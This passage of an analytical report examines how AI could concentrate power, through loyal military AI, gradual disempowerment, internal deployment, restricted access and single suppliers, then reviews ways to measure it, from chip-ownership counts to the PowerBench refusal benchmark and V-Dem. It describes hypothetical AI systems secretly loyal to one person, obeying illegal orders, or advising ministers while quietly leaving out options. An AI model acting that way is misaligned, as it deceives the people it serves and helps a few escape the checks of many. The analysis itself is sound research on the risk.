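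People sometimes refuse good orders too. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many local officials in the South spent years delaying desegregation. Losing this check would therefore sometimes help a good government do what it should, but it would still let fewer people do more without anyone else's agreement.

### Seizing power on purpose

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They wrote in 2025 that such systems would need capabilities far beyond those of existing ones. A head of state could staff an army or a ministry with such systems and have them obey him personally.

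In one scenario, a country threatened by a rival buys military robots in a hurry. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots may later obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused, even if nobody involved was planning a coup. Someone might also build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, and others could find this hard to detect.

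Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI to be blindly loyal by default, because military and government systems would attract a lot of scrutiny. But leaders would have reasons to push for loyal systems, and scrutiny tends to weaken in a crisis. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what the law requires.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar agreed with the objection that armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly, but said this made her more worried, because an army with little practice at vetting AI might suddenly have to adopt it fast, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. This is a good reason not to rely on slow procurement, though it doesn't show that armies will have to rush.

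Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders. That would turn an unwritten check into a written one, which outsiders could read and test before anyone relied on it, as they cannot do with a human army. But customers may not want a system that refuses. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic, it relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from government researchers. Those questions were not about a coup, but the case shows that a government can treat a refusal as a product defect.

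### Losing the check by accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Citizens influence a state openly by voting, but also because it needs their taxes, their work and their service as soldiers and police. A government that badly mistreats the population risks losing the support of its soldiers and police, who come from that population.

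Each step that removes these checks could have an ordinary reason. A ministry might automate an office to save money, and an army might automate because its rivals have. If AI companies' profits eventually supplied most of the government's revenue, the government would have much less to lose by ignoring citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

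Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. Hadshar roughly estimated, from memory, that oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which would be reassuring for other established democracies. Or 30 per cent may be too little to free a government from depending on its taxpayers, in which case AI revenue could do more damage than oil did. Norway differs from the other countries in both respects, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

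Kulveit and colleagues point out that if voters demanded and won a share of the wealth from AI, they would be living on payments from a government that no longer depended on them. Hadshar adds that people without jobs cannot strike. Her interviewer replied that retired and unemployed people already have the vote, and that governments in rich democracies broadly represent their interests. This is a fair objection, since pensioners in particular often benefit from election results. Their example shows that people can have political influence without working, but no country has tested whether they would keep it if almost the whole population were out of work.

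Even if ordinary people lost their influence, power might not become concentrated. In some of the futures Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies, ministries and AI systems all follow their own incentives, and no small group of people can steer the result.

It may be hard to tell early on whether someone is seizing power or a country is drifting towards concentrated power without anyone planning it. Suppose one minister automates a tax office to save money, and another does it to get rid of inspectors who would refuse to harass his opponents. Both might buy the same software. One clue is what they automate first, since a minister who wants to save money would probably start with routine work rather than the unit that had just refused an order. Another is whether the software's instructions put a particular person above the law.

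### AI that stays inside the company

Internal deployment is an organisation's use of an AI system it built, whether or not it also releases that system to others. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and think some may never be released. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so automating their work is especially valuable to an AI company. A company that got far enough ahead by doing this might prefer to keep its best systems to itself rather than sell them to rivals.

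A company that secretly used AI to do much of its work would weaken two checks on its power. Customers, competitors and officials couldn't respond to the system, because they wouldn't know about it unless a law made the company report it. The company would also need fewer staff, so those staff would have less influence over it. If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's research in 2023, the directors could have ignored the employees' letter threatening to quit much more easily.

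Companies already use AI for a lot of their own work. According to Stix and colleagues, Google used it to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He seems to have been too optimistic about the timing, since Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote just over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

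That figure doesn't mean Anthropic could do without 80 per cent of its engineers. If engineers still have to decide what to build and check the results, losing one might hurt the company more than before, because each now supervises more work. Hadshar thinks manual workers in the wider economy might similarly gain bargaining power for a while if AI takes over office work first.

Outsiders also have to wait for new models. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still hadn't released it when Davidson and colleagues published their report the following April. A four-month delay would matter far more if AI could do all of AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would then produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within the first four months. The models available to the public could be as far behind the company's internal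 ones as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

The sudden acceleration is a forecast, unlike the delay, which has been observed. There is much less evidence about how companies supervise the AI systems they use internally. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use these systems with little scrutiny, but acknowledge that no public evidence supports or contradicts this.

### Access for a chosen few

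Davidson and colleagues predicted in 2025 that developers would probably keep advanced hacking capabilities from the public for safety reasons. This has started to happen. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

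An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so there is a strong safety reason to give defenders a head start. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes such dangers seriously but warns that a handful of private companies are starting to decide who can work at the frontier. He wants a shared research effort with enough money to compete, rather than making everything open.

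People with similar AI tools can examine one another's claims and defend themselves, so restricting access to AI removes a check. If a company chooses who may test its best system, it can leave out its harshest critics. It may not need to, since testers who want to keep their access may soften their criticism without being asked.

Access can also become unequal within a company. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers were using versions of its models with fewer safeguards than the public ones. Davidson and colleagues think chief executives might go further and demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, perhaps arguing that it would make them more productive. Heads of state might do the same in the name of national security. These are forecasts, but a company's staff would find such a demand hard to refuse.

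A company may restrict access to a model for safety, to gain an advantage over everyone else, or for both reasons, and its published policy may be the same in each case. The policy would be more reassuring if the restrictions also applied to executives, people outside the company helped choose the testers, and more people got access after defenders had time to prepare.

### Depending on one supplier

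A government with several AI suppliers can drop one that behaves badly. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one company had a long lead over its rivals, government departments and the armed forces might have to rely on it alone. The company could then influence policy without making a threat, because ministers would know they could lose access to its AI.

The government would also find it hard to check what it was buying. Hadshar points out that the only AI systems capable of examining the leading company's products might be the company's own.

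The evidence from 2026 mostly points the other way, since the Department of War had other suppliers when it gave up Claude. We can't tell from this what would happen if one supplier were far ahead of the rest.

Relying on one supplier could also strengthen the government at its citizens' expense. Stead and Hobbs warn that someone with privileged access to the AI used in government administration and law enforcement could overwhelm the institutions meant to restrain them. That person might work for the supplier or for the president. If every police department used the same system, changing one instruction could achieve what once required thousands of officers to agree to carry out an order.

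Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several providers. This helps only if the products are independent. If three contractors built their products on the same underlying model, all three products could fail, or obey the wrong person, at the same time.

### Who decides what the options are?

AI could end up supplying a government's policies, much as the head of sales supplied the president's at Dahl's imaginary XYZ Corporation.

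Suppose data centres are causing an electricity shortage and a minister asks an AI system what to do. The system lists only three of the six workable options, leaving out a charge on data centres, and the minister freely chooses one of the three. A researcher who traced the decision would attribute it to her and find no discussion of the charge.

The omission might reflect the interests of the company that built the system. But the list would be the same if the system had learned from documents that rarely mentioned such charges, or if it had good reasons to think the charge would fail.

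Human advisers leave things out too, but a minister usually has several, and they disagree and sometimes leak. If every department used the same AI, they might all overlook the same option. 80,000 Hours imagines a president who proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A council in which one of the companies has great influence produces economic models that predict disaster, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

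Hadshar was more concerned about AI misleading journalists and judges than the general public, because she expects them to need AI to keep up with their reading. If they all relied on biased systems, the bias would first affect the people responsible for checking the powerful. Her interviewer doubted that AI could mislead people so easily, since few users would expect ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI, and cited research suggesting that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to fool than others assume. Hadshar accepted that things might turn out fine.

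This is still a forecast, but we can test AI advisers for bias more easily than human ones. A researcher can ask the same question a thousand times, changing only the name of the company that would benefit, and see whether the AI offers different options. Comparing systems from different developers would help reveal options that one of them tends to leave out.

### Could AI spread power instead?

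All four routes are much less dangerous if developers keep competing. A company that withholds its best model gives up revenue it may need to build the next one. Governments can switch suppliers, and one company's AI can expose a bias in another's. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer leading developers in future, but they also report that the number of groups producing the most expensive models in one data set rose from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty after that.

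It also gets cheaper to catch up, so more groups could afford to match an existing leading model even as fewer could afford to develop the next one. According to Davidson and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, while the cost of developing a leading model rises by a factor of 2.5. If a leading model cost $900 million today and the cost of matching it fell in line with computing, a rival could match it for $300 million next year and $100 million the year after. A new leading model would cost about $5.6 billion in two years.

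Open-weight models spread these abilities further. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, performed nearly as well as the leading models with relatively little computing power. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind the leading models, companies can't restrict access to a capability for long.

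A gap of a few months is reassuring at the recent pace of progress. In Davidson's faster scenario, the same gap could equal several years of progress at that pace, and a small group might use its lead before anyone caught up. Whether open-weight models prevent power from concentrating therefore depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research, which may turn out to be very little.

Wider access to expertise could help people who have never been able to afford it. A tenants' association with no lawyer would gain more from getting one than a landlord with fifty lawyers would gain from another. Hadshar replies that rich people and companies will be able to run far more AI than anyone else, without the difficulty of finding, persuading and managing human staff. Both could be right, depending on the task. Cheap AI might make trials fairer, because a side that already has many lawyers gains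 little from more. But a government that wants to watch everyone may still benefit from more analysts even when it already has a thousand.

Elected politicians, rival companies and wealthy people would also resist a takeover by one group, since they would lose their own power, and a would-be dictator might worry that his AI would turn on him. Hadshar argues that today's checks developed to work at human speed and may fail if AI makes events move much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the last hundred years of technological change happening to people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties before any such speed-up begins.

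AI could also make hidden influence easier to find. Software could map people's ties from company registers, donations, lobbying records and ministers' diaries, much as Padgett and Ansell mapped ties in Florence from a history book. A local newspaper might be able to afford an investigation that once needed a team of researchers.

Replacing officials with AI might leave better records. An instruction to an AI system can leave a log, while a minister's phone call to a regulator may leave no trace. But the log would help a court or a parliamentary committee only if it could obtain it, and the organisation running the system might control what was kept. Replacing officials would also remove potential witnesses, because some officials who received improper orders could remember them and testify, even if their boss had destroyed the paperwork.

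## What do current measures of AI-related power count?

The most detailed figures on power and AI cover hardware, because a purchase of a million computer chips almost always leaves a record, while an improper command may not. Newer proposals try to measure relationships between governments, companies and the public, which is closer to what Dahl meant by power but much harder to do.

### Who owns the chips?

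Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that could do as many operations per second.

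Chip makers don't publish lists of who bought what, so Epoch AI starts from their reported sales and divides the chips among owners using analysts' estimates, press reports and the buyers' own accounts. Most of the error margins in its *AI Chip Sales* span roughly a factor of two. Epoch AI first estimated the five companies' share at the start of 2024 at about 60 per cent. Later revisions moved that estimate by three percentage points, which is a large change given that the share has risen by eight points since then.

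The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, chips sold during 2026 would provide around 60 per cent of the computing power in place at the end of the year.

Nvidia's share of AI chips depends on what is counted. Stead and Hobbs put it at 83 per cent of the market by value in early 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by an investment firm, counts how often research papers mention each chip, and about 91 per cent of those mentions are of Nvidia's. Nvidia's share of computing power is lower. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. Those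 chips make up roughly 19 per cent of the total, which leaves at most about 81 per cent for Nvidia and every other chip maker combined.

A figure can also change as people repeat it. Stead and Hobbs write that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, in which those three plus Meta and Oracle own 71 per cent. Meta owns about 10 per cent, so the other four own only about 61 per cent, and that includes Oracle's share.

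### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the landlord. In September 2026 Epoch added estimates of who uses the chips, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | Capacity used at end of 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
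|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders have to guess how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, search, advertising and cloud customers.

These five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents between them, but their share of the world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, perhaps 16 million of these were running, and the five developers' share would be 38 per cent. If it takes two quarters, perhaps 12 million were running, and their share would be 51 per cent. Epoch judged in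 May that the five probably used less than half, with the rest going to uses such as recommending videos, generating images and running other companies' models.

OpenAI and Anthropic might not stay at that level for long. In Epoch's illustration, two developers together start with a fifth of the world's capacity and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Epoch doesn't offer this as a forecast, since chip production may not keep up.

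Counting who owns AI chips misses some large shifts in who uses them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about twice as much capacity as SpaceXAI. If Anthropic had already been renting Colossus 1 then, it would have been using nearly five times as much. The deal didn't change the ownership figures, because SpaceX still owns the chips. Epoch AI's table of record-breaking data centres lists owners and users separately, but it names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the rows for 2024, when the site's owner was running its own models there.

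The ownership figures can also rise when nothing important has happened. If a developer sold a data centre to Microsoft and immediately rented it back for twenty years, the five companies' share would go up, even though the same people would be running the same models on the same machines.

Counting AI chips by user rather than owner shows who has the use of them now, but a tenant can lose its chips when the lease ends. Neither count shows who would give way in a dispute. Nvidia dominates the chip market, but Epoch AI notes that four or five customers have supplied about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so each side could do the other a lot of harm. Google is in a better position than most buyers because it can design its own chips.

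### Counting money

Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud and data-centre businesses, have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch expected global spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Spending is a questionable sign of power when the money has to come from someone else. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of the five big owners was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to use its savings, borrow or bring in partners. Some data centres already serve as collateral for loans, and outside investors own part of others. A ranking by investment would move a company up even as its lenders gained a say in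 what it does. It might also move a company up for paying more for the same chips.

Lobbying is harder to count. American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which issues they raise, but not how much they spend on each issue. The reports don't show how much a company like Google spent on AI rather than privacy or tax, so any figure for AI's share of lobbying is a guess.

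Campaign money is easier to trace to AI, at least when a group exists to influence AI policy, but the totals can mislead. In August 2025, investors and executives who opposed strict regulation launched a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group that wanted more regulation. Adding these sums would make the AI industry look united, when its members were funding opposing sides.

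A company may also spend more on lobbying because it is losing. If Crenson was right about Gary, a count of lobbying money would have missed U.S. Steel's influence completely.

### Squaring the shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index turns a list of market shares into a single number. To calculate it, square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, is 10,000 for a market with one company and 100 for a market split equally among a hundred companies. American competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine, and their 2023 guidelines treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

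Suppose five AI companies each have 20 per cent of a market. Squaring each share and adding the results gives a concentration score of 5 × 20², or 2,000. If one lender can tell three of the companies what to do, and we count those three as a single company with 60 per cent, the score becomes 60² + 20² + 20², or 4,400. No market share has changed, so anyone using published shares would still get 2,000.

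The score of 4,400 is more informative, but we can calculate it only if we already know that the lender can direct those three companies. It also assumes that the lender can direct them on everything. The closest real case is probably the Department of War's demand for "any lawful use" terms. If three suppliers agreed, the department would have overcome their objections on that question, but it still couldn't set their prices or choose their next product. So a single market could need a different effective score for each disputed issue.

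An index of chip designers' market shares also leaves out the suppliers they have in common. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, so rival designers can depend on the same factories.

The score also depends on how the analyst defines the market. If the five developers in Epoch's table are the whole market for computing capacity, their shares run from 10 to 28 per cent and the index is about 2,200. If the market is all 16 million H100 equivalents that may have been running, the same five contribute only about 325 points to the index, and other holders add to that. The narrower definition suits a question about who can build the most advanced models, and the broader one suits a question about who can get computing capacity at all.

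A higher score doesn't always mean weaker competition. Suppose one company has 60 per cent of a market, a second has 20 per cent and two more have 10 per cent each. If the two smallest merge, the index rises from 4,200 to 4,400, but the leader may now face a stronger competitor.

### Scoring relationships between groups

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose to measure power between groups instead of counting what each group owns. They begin with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over the other three, which makes twelve relationships. For each relationship, they would score the four dimensions Dahl used (base, means, scope and amount), the cost to the group exerting power and the cost to the group subject to it. That makes 72 scores, and dividing the groups into smaller ones would add more.

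The costs are a good addition because they show differences that a market share would not. Anthropic could easily afford to lose its contract with the Department of War, but the supply chain designation made refusing the department's terms much more expensive. However, Kim and colleagues describe the second cost in two ways, once as the cost of complying and once as the cost of refusing. A higher cost of complying makes people resist more, while a higher cost of refusing makes them resist less, so someone would have to settle which one is meant before scoring anything.

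They would publish a profile of each group, the scores for each relationship and a written report. A diagram would join the groups with arrows, with thicker arrows where one group has more power over another. The purpose is to follow changes over time, not to make every arrow equally thick, since governments, for example, should have more power to pass laws than companies do.

Combining the scores could hide or reverse those changes. In an invented example, the technology sector's power over government scores 80 for its base and 40 for its means one year, and 60 for each the next. The combined score stays at 60 if the two count equally, but it falls from 67 to 60 if the base counts double and rises from 53 to 60 if the means count double. Kim and colleagues accept that the dimensions may not be comparable, and their design also lets readers look at each one separately.

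### Who would choose the indicators?

A panel of experts would decide which groups to include, what to count for each dimension and where to find the data. Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity matters because a campaigner might otherwise hesitate to contradict a famous researcher or someone from a big technology company.

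Kim and colleagues would find the first experts through people they already know, then ask those experts to suggest others. This resembles the reputational method that Hunter used in Atlanta, and it can go wrong in the same way, since people tend to recommend others who see the world as they do. Kim and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest a second round of recruitment, with open calls, to find people the first round missed. Their panel would choose indicators rather than name the powerful directly, as Hunter's judges did, so outsiders could more easily spot a mistake the panel shared. But the panel would include people from technology companies, who would help decide how to measure their own employers' power.

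*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts put power centralization among the five most severe of 24 risks. They gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues say that these numbers summarise what experts believe. The numbers could rise after a frightening news story even if no one had gained power, and a secret deal that no expert had heard about would not change them.

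In October 2025, Kim and colleagues published a design for the AI Power Disparity Index, but no scores. Their article covers the theory, which is the first of ten steps in the handbook they follow for building indexes of this kind.

### What the index would leave out

Kim and colleagues restrict the index to power that somebody exercises over others. Counting only exercised power risks the exercise fallacy, although their list of bases of power would include some unused power. It is unclear how the panel would score a threat that nobody has had to make.

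Treating each group as a single node may be a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues write that none of the groups is monolithic, and they expect the final version to divide some of them. But with their initial four groups, the 2023 fight over Sam Altman's dismissal would not show up, because OpenAI's directors, its employees and Microsoft all belong to the technology sector. The conflict between the Department of War and the judge in California who ruled against it would not show up either, since both are part of the government. The shift of power that people worry about most, from many officials to one president, would also happen within the government node.

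The index could also give a false alarm. Kim and colleagues take two recent trends, falling hardware costs and the wide availability of capable models, as signs that the technology sector is gaining on everyone else. Cheaper hardware helps technology companies, but it also helps a university that couldn't previously afford to run a large model, and a campaign group can use a capable model to check a company's claims. An indicator that treated every drop in chip prices as a gain for the technology sector would sometimes be wrong about which way power had shifted.

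### Measuring how much still depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how far economies, cultures and states still rely on humans, because they argue that people could lose influence without anyone setting out to take it. They propose metrics for each of the three areas, but only some have usable data.

| Proposed metric | What data exist |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Official figures going back decades |
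| AI's share of national income | National accounts have no separate line for it |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Companies don't report this |
| AI spending that no person supervises | Companies don't report this |
| Share of popular content that AI created | Partial estimates, often from detection software that makes mistakes |
| Relationships between people and AI systems | Some surveys |
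| Complexity of legislation | Anyone can count the words and cross-references in published laws |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Some official lists, which mostly omit security work |
| Whether voting still affects policy | Studies of public opinion, whose authors disagree about how to read them |

Similar metrics have been suggested for research. Epoch reported in October 2026 that 17 per cent of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using a language model. The true figure could be much higher, because scientists may use one without mentioning it. An acknowledgement also doesn't show whether the model corrected the grammar or chose the experiment.

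Labour's share of income has the best data. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, which makes a large fall easy to notice. A fall would be worrying if it happened because companies no longer needed workers. But Norway's labour share dropped in 2022 when soaring gas prices raised the profits of its oil and gas industry. Norwegian workers had not become less necessary or lost any political rights.

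Labour's share of income can also stay the same while bargaining power shifts. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 clerks earning $50,000 each with ten AI researchers earning $5 million each. Its wage bill is still $50 million, so labour's share doesn't change. But the number of people who could damage the company by walking out has fallen from 1,000 to ten. The salaries are invented, but Epoch mentions the very large pay packages that Meta offered top researchers in 2025.

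The complexity of legislation is a weaker measure. Kulveit and colleagues use it as a proxy for whether people can still understand the law. But one of the most dangerous laws of the twentieth century, the Enabling Act of 1933, had only five articles, and it let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. A law might also be long because it spells out what officials may not do.

All these metrics compare people with AI, so they can fail to show a change in which people are in charge. If three men took over a government and made every important decision themselves, AI's share of those decisions would be zero, which might even look reassuring. The metrics can also rise without a shift in power. If a publisher used AI to translate thousands of books into languages with few readers, AI's share of published text would rise sharply, but readers would gain access to books without losing influence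 to anyone.

### Will a model help someone take power?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help someone gain more power. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 768 requests in English. Each request described a situation and asked for help without proposing a method. A quarter of the requests were controls, in which no power would change hands but models might refuse for another reason. One kind of control, for example, asked how a type of scam works.

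| Type of request | What would happen | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | Nobody gains or loses power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power-grabbing requests most often, then disempowerment requests, then self-empowerment requests. The refusal rates for self-empowerment and disempowerment add up to only 17.6 per cent, so something about a power grab beyond one person's gain and another's loss seems to lead models to refuse. Models also refused more often when more people stood to lose. The refusal rate for power grabbing was 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

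The requests also varied in how powerful the user already was. Martorell and colleagues found no clear effect of this existing power within any one type of request. When they combined the three types, models refused established and dominant users slightly more often than newcomers. This is mildly reassuring, since the opposite pattern would help powerful people get further ahead.

Another AI model decided which answers counted as refusals. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 88 per cent of a sample of 60 answers, which is good enough for comparing large groups of requests. The tests had more important limits. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and an early check on eight models suggested that models refuse less often when they reason. They also sent each request only once, so they don't know what a persistent user could get.

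A refusal rate measures how often models refuse to help, and Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how the help models do give shifts power. If a model helps a mayor and her opponent equally often, the gap in power between them may still widen, because the mayor can order officials to act on the advice while her opponent can only publish it. Or the mayor may gain nothing, because her lawyers had already given her the same advice.

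The average refusal rate can also make refusals look like a stronger barrier than they are. The most cautious model refused about 35 per cent of the power-shifting requests and the most permissive about 1 per cent. Someone refused by the cautious model can switch to the permissive one, and if that model is good enough for the job, refusals by the other 23 do little to stop them.

PowerBench would also miss a change in who has access to a model. A few testers had access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities, which the public lacked, and no test of the public version could have detected that advantage. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps for itself, either. PowerBench's refusal rate can also change when nobody's real power does. Fiction is one of the eight settings for its requests, so a developer that made its model more willing to help with power grabs in stories would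 lower the refusal rate without giving anyone more power in the real world.

To learn where the help goes, researchers would need to know who asks for it and what they do next. Martorell and colleagues made a start by weighting each model by its traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Most of its users are software developers, and one model accounted for 40 per cent of the weight.

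## What could a monitoring scheme detect, and what would it miss?

To warn the public that AI was moving power into fewer hands, the people running a monitoring scheme would have to collect several kinds of evidence regularly and decide how much change should raise an alarm. A chip count or refusal rate from a single year would not be enough. Nobody runs such a scheme for AI, but people have tackled similar problems. Researchers score how democratic each country is, Ukraine passed a law to identify its oligarchs, and Britain keeps a public register of the people who control companies.

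### Scoring democracies

Anyone can look up whether a parliament has the legal right to investigate the president, but it takes judgement to say whether it actually investigates. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project, therefore uses expert coding, in which specialists use their judgement to score cases against a written questionnaire. It has more than 4,000 experts, and about five usually score each country for each year.

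One question is about political killings by the state. A country scores 0 if its leaders approve of systematic killings and 4 if there are none. Between those extremes, experts have to decide whether killings happen occasionally or only in a few isolated cases, and one expert may give a 2 where another gives a 3. Simply averaging their scores would mix differences between countries with differences between experts.

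Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how V-Dem deals with this. They assume that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error, then compares it with personal thresholds:

P(score of k) = F((τₖ − z) ÷ σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) ÷ σ)

Here z is the true level, τₖ is the highest level the expert would score as k, and σ is the typical size of the expert's errors. F turns a distance from a threshold into a probability.

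Suppose a country's true level is 1. A lenient expert gives at least a 3 to any country they perceive as above 0.5, while a strict one requires 1.5. If both experts' errors follow a bell curve with σ = 1, the lenient expert has a 69 per cent chance of giving the country at least a 3, and the strict one 31 per cent. To tell whether a low score reflects a strict expert or a badly governed country, V-Dem asks some experts to score several countries, or descriptions of imaginary ones. It also gives less weight to experts who seem to make large errors.

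This correction fails if all the experts become stricter together. In the formula, raising every threshold by 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the country's true level by 0.5, because only the difference between them matters. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues accept that the model would probably miss such a shift, although V-Dem takes other steps to make it less likely. Their team includes the director of the V-Dem Institute.

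### Is democracy in decline?

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, a 2024 paper by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, suggested that such a shift might have happened. Average democracy scores had slipped over the previous decade, so they looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgement to establish.

They found little sign of it. Governing parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but the number murdered for their work had been falling since about 2008.

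Experts might have become harsher because newspapers were writing more about threats to democracy, or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that election results don't reveal. Little and Meng thought harsher experts probably explained at least part of the difference, because leaders who had become better at subtle cheating should have been winning more often. They recognised that a leader who has become unpopular may need to cheat just to win as often as before, but they knew of no evidence for this.

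Knutsen and colleagues replied that general pessimism among experts should have lowered scores almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not clearly change in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression were also more likely to fall than scores for elections. Because experts can revise their old scores, Knutsen and colleagues checked whether more pessimistic experts had lowered their scores for earlier years. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had changed any score, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism.

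The check on old scores is weak evidence, because an expert who has become stricter may not revise answers from years ago. The uneven pattern is more convincing, though experts could have become gloomier only about countries in the news.

Knutsen and colleagues also doubted that the facts were as objective as they looked. In one of the election data sets that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same case agreed between 58 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Coders can also agree completely on a bad measure. If a country counted as democratic whenever its official name contained the word "democratic", every coder would classify North Korea as a democracy. Many of Little and Meng's indicators were also easy to satisfy, so a government could do a lot of damage to democracy before its score fell.

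*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known indices. It found that democracy began to decline later, and declined less, than some of those indices had suggested. In their answer to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng wrote that everyone in the debate agreed some countries were becoming less democratic. The disagreement is about the average across countries. Anyone monitoring AI's effect on power would also have to choose between counts of observable facts, which miss subtle changes, and judgements, which may be swayed by news coverage.

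### Ukraine's list of oligarchs

Ukraine's 2021 law on oligarchs applied to individuals. It classed people as oligarchs if they met three of four criteria:

- They took part in political life.
- They had significant influence over the mass media.
- They controlled a natural monopoly or a company that dominated its market.
- They and their companies had assets worth more than a million times the official subsistence minimum, which came to more than $80 million at the time.

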